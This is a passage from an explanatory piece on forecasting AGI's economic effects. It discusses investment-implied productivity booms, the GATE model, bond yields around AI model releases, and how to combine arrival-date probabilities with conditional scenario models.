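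Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also makes the share smaller, because the difference between them then counts as uncertainty within a scenario. With the median forecasts, keeping all three scenarios separate would raise the share from 5 percent to between 8 and 9 percent.

More importantly, the scenarios all describe 2030, and none contains a date for AGI. An economist who thinks slow progress until 2030 could still lead to AGI by 2040 will give a wide range for growth in 2050, and the method counts that width as uncertainty within the slow scenario. Some of the largest part may therefore be uncertainty about when AGI arrives. The 2030 forecasts have the opposite problem because they cover average growth from 2025 to 2029, which a breakthrough in 2029 would barely affect.

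The institute also caps growth at 10 percent when it pools the distributions, so that a few extreme forecasts do not dominate the variance. Some AI experts forecast growth well above the cap. The cap is reasonable for describing typical opinion, but it removes the outcomes for which the date of AGI's arrival matters most.

Respondents may have imagined different levels of AI under the same label, so some of their apparent disagreement about economics may be disagreement about AI. The institute acknowledges this but thinks the effect is small. Respondents whose written explanations departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, expecting faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

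### What AI investment implies

Firms that spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres presumably expect to earn the money back. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts from this premise and uses the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to calculate how much more productive AI must become for the investment to pay off.

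| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, billions of dollars | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| As a share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP. The 2026 forecast has held up so far. Plans that Fortune reported in October total as much as $740 billion for the year, excluding Oracle.

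The model has an AI sector and a sector for everything else. The AI sector's output is z^(2/3) · K^(1/3), where K is its capital and z its productivity. Wachter and Wachter assume that the last dollar invested just breaks even. It must then earn a required return of 15 percent a year plus the 25 percent of its value that equipment loses each year:

(1/3) · (z/K)^(2/3) = 0.15 + 0.25

If a boom multiplies z by B, firms have to multiply K by B before the equation holds again. The AI sector's initial capital is $620 billion, because replacing a quarter of it every year costs the $155 billion that the firms spent in 2022. From 2024 to 2027 they spend $2,452 billion, or 3.95 times that stock, so

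3.95 = 0.25 + (B − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × B

The terms on the right cover replacement in the first year, expansion, and three years of replacement for the larger stock. The solution is B = 2.7, which means that AI has to become 2.7 times as productive. The required return is the same before and after the boom, so it does not affect B, but the spending plans do. Three quarters of the $2,452 billion falls in 2026 and 2027, and no firm had published a forecast for 2027 when Wachter and Wachter wrote. If spending in 2027 only equals spending in 2026, B falls to 2.4.

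To forecast GDP, Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50 percent chance of another boom of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030.

| Further booms | Probability | AI sector's share of output | GDP gain from AI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| One | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% |

These gains are additional to ordinary growth. Wachter and Wachter label the last row "singularity", but output in it remains finite.

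### What the data identify and what they do not

Company accounts show what the firms spent up to 2025. The figure of 2.7 also depends on the firms carrying out their later spending plans and being right, on average, about breaking even.

Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 percent yearly chance, rather than deriving it from investment data, because it expresses the greatest possible uncertainty about whether something will happen. In support they cite the wide spread of AI forecasts, including those on the forecasting site Metaculus. In March 2026 the median date for AGI there was about 2028, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from late 2026 to 2031. Lowering the yearly chance to 20 percent reduces the average gain by 2030 from 26 to 12 percent but leaves every spending figure unchanged, so the probabilities in the table are not market estimates.

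Share prices give a probability of an AI boom in the years after 2030, but only with further assumptions. Wachter and Wachter start from the 2.7 percent yield on 30-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds and add an assumed 5 percent for the risk of holding shares, which gives an expected return of about 8 percent a year. Dividends provide only 1 percentage point of that return, so investors must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. A boom adds 169 percent to AI productivity, so a 4 percent chance of one each year gives average growth of 7 percent. This calculation attributes all dividend growth to AI booms. If ordinary growth accounted for 2 of the 7 points, the yearly chance of a boom would be 3 percent.

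The break-even assumption may be wrong in either direction. Managers may be investing too much in a bubble, as telecommunications firms did when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Several firms may each be investing as if they will win most of the market, which they cannot all do. But cautious managers, or firms protecting a monopoly, would invest too little, and the true boom would be larger than 2.7. To test the case in which each firm expects to be the only survivor, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each firm. The implied boom ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so even then managers must expect a large gain, rightly or wrongly.

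Even reliable probabilities of these booms would not give a date for AGI, because the model does not include which tasks machines can do. In the model, a boom makes the AI sector more productive while the other sector continues as before.

### Actual spending and GATE's planner

Wachter and Wachter find AI investment high enough to imply a major productivity boom, but it is far below what GATE recommends. GATE's planner invests about $25 trillion in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. The five firms spent $381 billion that year, which is one sixty-sixth as much and about 0.35 percent of world output. Investment looks high in Wachter and Wachter because they compare it with spending in 2022, and low here because GATE's figure is the best plan for an economy that can automate everything.

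The comparison is rough. The five firms' total includes some warehouses and offices, and it leaves out other companies, such as xAI and several smaller data-centre owners that together spent about $38 billion in 2025. GATE's total includes research as well as chips. But correcting for such differences would not close the 66-fold gap.

The gap in computing power is much smaller, because chip costs in GATE rise so steeply that most of the planner's extra money pays for speed. With GATE's default cost equation, spending $381 billion a year adds 159 percent to the world's stock of computing power. Spending the whole $25 trillion on chips would add about 545 percent, only 3.4 times as much.

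Investors may spend less than the planner because they think full automation is far off or impossible, or because they expect competitors and customers to receive most of its benefit. When Epoch AI tested these explanations by adding research spillovers and even odds of a permanent limit, the planner's investment fell only to about 15 percent of world output, so they are not enough in that form. Financing is another constraint, since no group of companies can direct a quarter of the world's output to one purpose. GATE may also exaggerate the reward by assuming that firms adopt AI at once and need no robots. Investors may also be slow. If the five firms' spending kept doubling every year, as it roughly does between 2025 and 2026, it would reach $25 trillion in 2031.

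These explanations imply different things about when AGI will arrive, and a forecaster can't distinguish between them by the size of the gap, so they can't treat one sixty-sixth as investors' probability of AGI. The gap is more useful as evidence against GATE's early dates, because the model reaches those dates by assuming investment that did not happen.

### Interest rates as a forecast

Almost everyone who saves or borrows affects interest rates, whereas investment data cover only a few firms. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise well before transformative AI arrives. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, as with GATE's planner, or if they expect AI to kill everyone. With less saving, lenders can demand higher rates.

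In the simplest version of the theory, the real rate is

r = ρ + m + η · g

where ρ is how strongly people prefer the present, m the yearly risk of extinction, g the expected growth of consumption, and η, as in GATE, how quickly extra consumption loses value. With ρ at 1 percent, no extinction risk and η at 1, growth of 2 percent a year gives a rate of 3 percent. Growth of 30 percent, the level at which Chow and colleagues call AI transformative, gives 31 percent.

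The rate on a long-term bond is roughly the average of the yearly rates until it matures, so it can reflect when investors expect growth to jump. If everyone knew that growth would jump to 30 percent in 20 years, a 30-year bond would have to pay about 12 percent. If the jump were only 10 years away, the bond would have to pay about 22 percent. The actual rate is 2.7 percent in Wachter and Wachter's data, so investors can't have confidently expected such a jump.

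A 30-year interest rate of 2.7 percent does not rule out a substantial probability that AI will make bondholders extremely rich or kill them. A bond is worth almost nothing to a holder who has become extremely rich or died, so its price depends mainly on the futures in which neither happens. If p is the probability that one of them happens early enough in the 30 years, the rate rises by about −ln(1 − p)/30. A 20 percent probability adds only 0.7 percentage points, and a 50 percent probability adds 2.3. To infer p from the observed rate, a forecaster has to know what the rate would be without AI. If that is 2 percent, an observed rate of 2.7 percent implies a probability of 19 percent. If it is 1 percent, the implied probability is 40 percent. Economists cannot observe the rate without AI, so this method gives no precise answer.

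In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish offered two readings of the low rates on 30- to 50-year bonds. Either transformative AI is unlikely within that time, or markets badly underestimate how soon it will come. Their definition of transformative AI also allows a third reading. AGI that raises growth to 4 or 5 percent, as Moll and Imas expect of very capable AI, would have only a small effect on rates even if everyone knew when it would arrive.

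### Objections to reading rates this way

The link between growth and interest rates is disputed. Chow and colleagues compare interest rates on inflation-protected bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with later growth, and find that higher rates were followed by faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. They confirm the link with survey data on expected inflation from 89 countries. Earlier studies, many of which used short-term rates, found a weak or even negative relationship. Long-term rates suit the question better, but inflation-protected bonds have existed for only a few decades, and the 20-year periods overlap so much that they provide few separate observations. None of the periods includes growth near 30 percent.

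Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that people's desire to save depends on the kind of economic growth they expect. If growth mostly gives people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar will matter less to them later. But they may want to save if growth brings new things worth buying, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life.

The effect of expected AGI on interest rates also depends on who gains from it. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, wages collapse while output grows rapidly. Workers who expect this should save more now, which pushes interest rates down even though average income is about to rise.

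Uncertainty works in the same direction, because people save as a precaution. Wachter and Wachter calculate how much this saving offsets the effect of expected growth on interest rates. With moderate risk aversion (a value of 3 in their model), a 4 percent yearly chance of a boom raises the safe interest rate from 3.6 to 4.2 percent, even if the AI sector makes up the whole economy. With a risk aversion of 6, the rate rises by less than 0.1 percentage points. The extra return that investors demand on shares increases far more, by about 3 percentage points when risk aversion is 3. In this model, investors could take very large AI booms seriously while bond rates hardly changed.

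### What bond yields did when new models came out

Changes in interest rates on days with AI news may be more informative than the level of rates, which can be hard to interpret. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies US government bond yields around major releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks later. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too.

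The drop was concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their predicted date for general AI closer. To test the result, Andrews and Farboodi compared the release dates with randomly chosen ones, removed up to three releases at a time and controlled for other economic news. The estimates still showed a drop, although not all of them were statistically significant.

Chow and colleagues' argument predicts the opposite if good AI news makes investors expect faster growth. Taken literally, a simple version of the theory implies that the average release lowered expected yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the first figure adds up to about 1.5 points, which is most of ordinary growth per person. This literal reading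 is hard to believe because, unless other news offset these changes, investors would have had to become extraordinarily gloomy while AI stocks boomed.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss several alternatives. AI news may shift wealth towards shareholders and lead buyers of safe bonds to expect to consume less. The gains may go to rich households that save much of their income and want safe places to put it. Or government bonds may become safer, because faster growth would improve public finances.

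Lustig, Kung and Paron develop the last explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. When US productivity growth rises, tax revenue rises with it, while spending on pensions and health care responds much less. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of government debt and, if markets took full account of it, lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points. Much smaller upward revisions in expected growth could therefore explain the falls in yields that Andrews and Farboodi found. The explanation requires Congress to keep the extra revenue, but Congress cut taxes after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

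A follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), complicates all of these accounts. It separates models that anyone can download from those that a company keeps to itself. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones. That pattern would make sense if investors expect open models to spread the gains widely and closed ones to concentrate them. It fits less easily with the fiscal explanation, since open models should also raise tax revenue if they raise growth. Comparing countries would be another way to test the fiscal explanation. If public finances are the main reason yields fall, good AI news should lower them most where governments owe the most.

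## Using the two kinds of model in a forecast

Surveys and markets give a forecaster rough probabilities, and conditional scenario models describe what would follow if AGI arrived on a given date. A weighted sum combines the two. For any outcome, such as labour no longer being scarce in a given year,

P(outcome) = Σ P(outcome | T) × P(T)

The sum covers every possible arrival date T, including "never". P(T) is the date distribution, and P(outcome | T) is the probability of the outcome if AGI arrives in year T.

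### A worked example

In Korinek and Suh's economy with capital fixed, labour stops being scarce after 2.7 years if T = 5 and after 10.9 years if T = 20. Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that this has happened by year 12 and holds the following illustrative views about dates.

| Case | P(T) | Labour stops being scarce | P(outcome by year 12, given T) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
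| AGI in year 5 | 25% | Year 2.7 | 1 | 25% |
| AGI in year 20 | 35% | Year 10.9 | 1 | 35% |
| No AGI | 40% | Never | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | | 60% |

If the forecaster moves the middle date from 20 to 30 years, labour in that case stays scarce for 16.3 years, and the total drops to 25 percent. The forecaster's views on economics and on whether AGI will ever come have not changed.

The ones and zeros in the table are assumptions too. If capital grows by 5 percent a year, labour in the twenty-year case stays scarce until about year 15, which also reduces the total to 25 percent. A forecaster who finds fixed and growing capital equally plausible should enter 0.5 for that case, which gives 42.5 percent. The zero for "no AGI" is too low, because wages can collapse when machines take over most tasks but never all. Replacing it with a 20 percent chance of such a collapse by year 12 would add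 8 points to the total.

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, reasoned in this way on an Epoch AI podcast. His median for AI capable enough to cause growth of 30 percent a year was 10 to 15 years away, but he was only 70 to 80 percent sure that such AI would cause it, so his median for the growth itself was 20 years or slightly more. With 75 percent in the formula, the probability of growth reaches 50 percent only when the capability is 67 percent likely to exist, so the median date for growth is the 67th percentile date for capability. With the date distribution in the table, the probability of such growth would never pass 0.6 × 0.75 = 45 percent, so there would be no median date.

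### One run at the average date

Running the model once at the average date is quicker, but it gives wrong answers. The average cannot include the "no AGI" case, which has no date, so 40 percent of the probability disappears at the start. In the other two cases, the average date is

(0.25 × 5 + 0.35 × 20) / 0.60 = 13.75 years

At T = 13.75, labour stops being scarce after 7.5 years. By then, labour has stopped being scarce in only 42 percent of the AGI cases and 25 percent of all cases.

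With fixed capital, the crossing time is proportional to T, so 7.5 years is the correct average of the two crossing times. But 7.5 years is not the time by which the crossing will probably have happened. For wages, which don't change in proportion to T, even the average is wrong.

| Year | Wage if T = 5 | Wage if T = 20 | Weighted average of the two | Wage in one run at T = 13.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
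| 4 | 0.50 | 1.22 | 0.92 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The single run overstates the wage in year 4 and understates it in year 8. In year 4 workers earn either 0.50 or 1.22, so a government that plans for the weighted average of 0.92 will be prepared for neither wage.

The error in output grows with time. If growth is 2 percent a year before AGI and 18 percent afterwards, output in year 30 is 69 times its initial level with T = 5 and 8 times with T = 20, for an average of 33. A single run with T = 13.75 gives 19, because it leaves out the T = 5 case, which accounts for most of the average.

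Percentiles are safer than averages because, if a later AGI date T always means a later crossing, the median date gives the median crossing time, and the same holds for the 10th and 90th percentiles. A forecaster who can run the model only a few times should therefore use several percentiles of the date distribution and keep the results separate.

That shortcut works only when the date is the only uncertain input. *GATE* explains that users can load ready-made sets in which every parameter takes its 5th percentile value, or every parameter its 95th. Running the model with these sets doesn't give the 5th or 95th percentile of the date. Two independent inputs both fall into their lowest 5 percent only 1 time in 400, and GATE has dozens of inputs.

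### When an early date comes with other changes

The weighted sum is arithmetically correct, but a forecaster can easily put the wrong number into it. P(outcome | T = 5) should be the probability of the outcome in worlds where AGI arrives in year 5. A forecaster who changes T from 20 to 5 in a conditional model and leaves everything else alone gets that probability only if those worlds are otherwise the same as worlds where AGI arrives in year 20.

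The date AGI arrives and the amount of capital in the economy probably aren't independent. One likely reason for AGI to arrive early is an investment boom, which would also leave the economy with more capital. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, for example, the capital stock in 2030 is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. With that much extra capital in Korinek and Suh's economy, labour stays scarce for 3.4 years instead of 2.7 when T = 5. If the forecaster attributes 60 percent of the chance of early AGI to such a boom and the rest to better algorithms, the probability that labour has stopped being scarce by year 3 falls from 25 percent to 10 percent.

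AGI may arrive late for a reason that also reduces the capital stock, such as a long slump that holds back investment. With 20 percent less capital, labour in the twenty-year case stops being scarce after 9.1 years instead of 10.9. The two crossing times are therefore closer together than the simple calculation suggests when investment affects both the arrival date and the capital stock.

A model that derives the date can help here, even if the forecaster doubts its dates. The forecaster can run it many times with different inputs, sort the runs by arrival date, and compare how much capital the economy has in the early and late runs. They can then enter each date into the conditional model with the matching amount of capital.

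Central banks face a similar problem, since they usually publish a scenario as one or two figures and leave the rest unstated. Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk*, fill in the rest by a method called entropic tilting. It adjusts the probabilities in a baseline forecast just enough to agree with the scenario's figures. Applied to AGI dates, each run of a model would get the weight

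new weight ∝ old weight × e^(τT)

with τ chosen so that the average date matches the scenario. Suppose three equally likely runs put AGI in years 5, 15 and 25, with capital 50, 20 and 0 percent above trend. The average date is year 15, and capital is on average 23 percent above trend. To move the average date to year 10, τ has to be −0.083, and the weights become 61.6, 26.8 and 11.6 percent. Average capital rises to 36 percent above trend without anyone having to guess it.

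Adrian and colleagues also measure how far a scenario departs from the baseline by calculating an effective number of runs, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it falls from 3 to 2.2. If it fell from 1,000 to 20, the scenario would contradict most of what the model implies, and the forecaster would have to doubt either the scenario or the model.

### Scenarios that nobody wrote down

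The sum also goes wrong if the list of cases is incomplete. Adrian and colleagues examined the scenarios that Federal Reserve staff prepared in December 2007, as a severe recession was beginning, and found that a very bad one was missing. They recommend adding an artificial "backstop" scenario with a wide spread of outcomes. If the backstop receives a lot of weight, the list probably omits an important risk.

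In the worked example, the forecaster might set aside 10 percent for cases not on the list and reduce the probabilities of the listed cases in proportion. A forecaster who has no idea what happens to wages in the unlisted cases can only say that the probability for year 12 is between 54 and 64 percent.

The central-bank method for choosing scenario weights does not carry over to AGI, because it relies on past data and no past data include the arrival of AGI. Adrian and colleagues choose weights that bring the combined scenarios as close as possible to a statistical forecast based on past data. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026) applies this method to US growth in 2019 as seen from December 2018. The baseline gets about 48 percent of the weight, a modest upside 15 percent, mild downsides 30 percent, and a recession that starts in the financial system 7 percent. Most of the weight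 moves to the baseline if a different statistical forecast is used, so even for ordinary growth the probabilities depend on the choice of forecast.

### Does deriving the date remove the guesswork?

A forecaster who uses a model to calculate the date of AGI, instead of choosing P(T), still has to start from the automation requirement M, so uncertainty about M becomes uncertainty about the date.

GATE's recommended range for M is 10^33 to 10^41 operations. By the start of 2025, the largest training run had used 5 × 10^25, and extra running time can make up for a factor of 316. The table shows how long it would take to close the remaining gap if effective training compute grows at a constant rate.

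| Automation requirement M | Years from 2025 at fivefold growth a year | Years from 2025 at tenfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 6.9 | 4.8 |
| 10^36.5 (default) | 11.9 | 8.3 |
| 10^41 | 18.3 | 12.8 |

For the default requirement, doubling the yearly growth factor from five to ten makes AGI arrive 3.6 years earlier. At fivefold growth, the arrival date varies by more than 11 years across the range for M. So even if a perfect theory of investment and research settled the growth rate, most of the spread in dates would remain. The spread is wider in GATE, because progress slows near its ceilings on hardware and software.

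Suppose the forecaster gives the three requirements probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 percent. At fivefold growth, the probability that AGI arrives before 2040 is 75 percent. If the forecaster gives them 10, 50 and 40 percent instead, it falls to 60 percent. The distribution of arrival dates is the forecaster's distribution for M, converted into years.

Averaging several such models does not help much if they share a source for M. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) points out that Davidson's model and GATE both took their requirement from the method in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, so if that method is wrong, both models are wrong in the same direction. Compute-based forecasts also have a mixed record. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted AGI in the late 2020s, which now looks far better than Hans Moravec's predicted date of 2010.

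Guessing M still has one advantage over guessing T, because the forecaster can learn from growth in computing power as well as from the passage of time. Someone who assigned probabilities of 25, 35 and 40 percent to AGI arriving in year 5, in year 20 and never must change them to 0, 47 and 53 percent if year 5 passes without AGI. But if a recession or a chip shortage had stopped compute from growing during those years, they would have provided almost no evidence about how much compute AGI requires. A forecaster with a distribution for M would keep it unchanged and predict later arrival dates. If training instead passed the equivalent of 10^33 operations without producing AGI, the forecaster could rule out that value of M, however few years it had taken.

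### Four questions to ask of a model

| Question | Models that assume the date or pace | Models that derive the date |
|---|---|---|
| When will AGI arrive? | No answer, because the user enters it | A date for each set of inputs |
| What happens then? | Output and wages, and in some models unemployment | In GATE, output and investment but no wages; in the AI Futures Project's model, mainly further AI progress |
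| What if policy changes spending on AI? | The effects of AI can change, but its timing can't | The date changes too, if spending affects progress in the model |
| Which observations would count against the model? | Automation goes as assumed, but wages or output do not follow | Investment, compute or automation leaves the calculated path |

Policy questions often need both kinds of model. Suppose we use a model that derives the date to estimate that a tax on chips would delay AGI from year 5 to year 6, much as Lifland estimated the effect of Anthropic's training delay. In Korinek and Suh's economy with fixed capital, the extra year keeps labour scarce for about half a year longer. But if the tax also leaves the economy with 10 percent less capital, labour stays scarce for only 0.3 years longer. A ministry that looked only at the date would overestimate how much workers gain from the tax.

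The last row of the table is the hardest to apply. If AGI has not arrived by year 5, Korinek and Suh's aggressive scenario no longer describes the world, but their economics may still be right. Evidence against their economics would be an economy in which machines could do 95 percent of tasks, capital was no more plentiful than today, and wages were still high. The 2026 scenarios from Korinek and colleagues allow an earlier test. If firms' use of AI follows the assumed path until 2028 but unemployment in office work does not, the speed of AI would not explain the error.

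GATE makes predictions that can be checked sooner, including growth of 23 percent in 2027. Its figure for AI investment in 2025 has already failed as a forecast. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* calls that figure unrealistic, while another Epoch AI article suggests that the world could be investing far too little. Both may be partly true, but under the second interpretation the model shows only what investment would be best, so no amount of actual spending could count against it. Anyone who forecasts with GATE should decide in advance which result would make them stop using it.

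Comparing a conditional result with an unconditional one can make compatible views look opposed. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu's projection that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years with the 18 percent yearly growth in Korinek's scenarios. Acemoglu's figure is a forecast, but Korinek's growth rate follows only if machines take over nearly all work. Someone who thinks this very unlikely within ten years could accept both. The article recommends watching which assumptions hold in the real economy, starting with which jobs AI can automate. That would help settle the remaining disagreement.

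### Imas's case for scenarios

Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, thinks economists should spend less time on personal forecasts. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas gave the example of David Ricardo, who around 1820 came to fear that machines would take over most paid work and leave people unemployed. Machines did take over those jobs, but the share of Americans of prime working age who have a job is now close to the record high it reached in 2000. Ricardo had not foreseen that cheaper goods would leave people with more money to spend on services, which created new jobs.

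Imas would instead start from an outcome, such as workers' share of income falling to zero or not changing at all, and work back to its causes. The share could stay the same if customers pay more for services that involve a person, such as a doctor who explains a diagnosis after machines have done everything else. It could fall to zero if automation keeps producing new things to buy, so that people spend less and less of their income on services from other people.

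Working back in this way shows which data to collect. In an experiment Imas described, people paid much more for a unique art print by a person than for one by AI. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human print dropped sharply, while the price of the AI print did not change. If buyers of most services behave like that, the premium for human work may not survive on a large scale. Imas says economists lack such data for most of the economy.

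In another example from the same interview, Patel asked whether AI could displace many workers without creating enough wealth to compensate them. Phil Trammell, now head of economics at Epoch AI, replied that this would require AI to be only slightly cheaper than the people it replaced, which he considered a narrow possibility. Economists can measure the difference in cost between AI and workers now, without knowing when AGI will arrive.

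Policymakers can use scenarios like this too. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's economic impacts before they arrive* announced a July 2026 workshop in Washington for unions, companies and civil society groups. Participants were to imagine a slow and a fast version of 2030, then work out what to start in 2026 to improve either one.

This approach is strongest when the same measure helps in every scenario. Otherwise, the choice depends on how likely each scenario is. A retraining programme that costs $1 billion, and saves $3 billion only in the fast scenario, is worth the money if that scenario has a probability above one third. The Lowy Institute's *Economic forecasts have never been more prominent or less reliable* describes the view that such probabilities may be unknowable when uncertainty is deep. But the government still has to decide whether to fund the programme, and either way it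 acts as if the probability were above or below one third.

Forecasters also need probabilities to infer causes from outcomes. In the worked example, suppose wages have collapsed by year 12, and that the chance of this without AGI was 20 percent. The total probability of a collapse was then 68 percent, of which 60 points came from the AGI cases, so the probability that AGI explains the collapse is 60/68, or about 88 percent. Without the original weights, the forecaster could list the possible causes but not say which was more likely.

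Imas has a good answer to this. He objects to individual forecasts, not to probabilities, and favours prediction markets and other ways of combining many people's views. Those could supply P(T), while economists work on P(outcome | T), which they know more about. He has also made a dated forecast, in his bet with Ben Moll about US growth.

Trammell, in the same conversation, was more willing to predict. He imagined a Mongolian economist in 1400 who assumed that the range of goods would never change. That economist might have expected automation to satisfy all demand for yurts and yogurt, leaving people to spend nearly everything on singers. But machines brought countless new goods, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell's central prediction is that this will happen again, though he accepts that it could go either way. Listing scenarios from the present is as prone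 to this mistake as forecasting from it, since the economist's list would not have included most of what people now buy.

### The case for explicit dates

The best argument for explicit dates is that they let forecasters discover their mistakes. In November 2023 Ege Erdil, then also at Epoch AI, predicted that leading AI companies might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year in about ten years. On the podcast with Barnett about a year and a half later, Erdil said they seemed likely to reach that range by 2028 or 2029. Progress in mathematics had also been faster than he expected. He shortened his forecast for AI that could do any remote job from 40 years to 30. If Erdil had only described a slow and a fast scenario, neither surprise would have obliged him to change his mind.

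Barnett asked whether someone who keeps moving their AGI forecast earlier should move it further at once. In principle they should, because a forecaster who can predict the direction of their next revision has not yet used all the evidence. Erdil replied that he had not revised his views often enough to reveal a bias. The question only arises for forecasters who have given a date.

Supporters of scenarios can reply that a missed date doesn't show which assumption failed. Erdil gave more weight to revenue than to mathematics because he thought it was better evidence of AI's economic value, but another forecaster could have drawn a different lesson from the same two errors. Models that derive the date help here because each run also gives a path for spending, compute and automated tasks. A forecaster who records those paths along with the AGI date can see, years before that date, which of them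 don't match what has happened.
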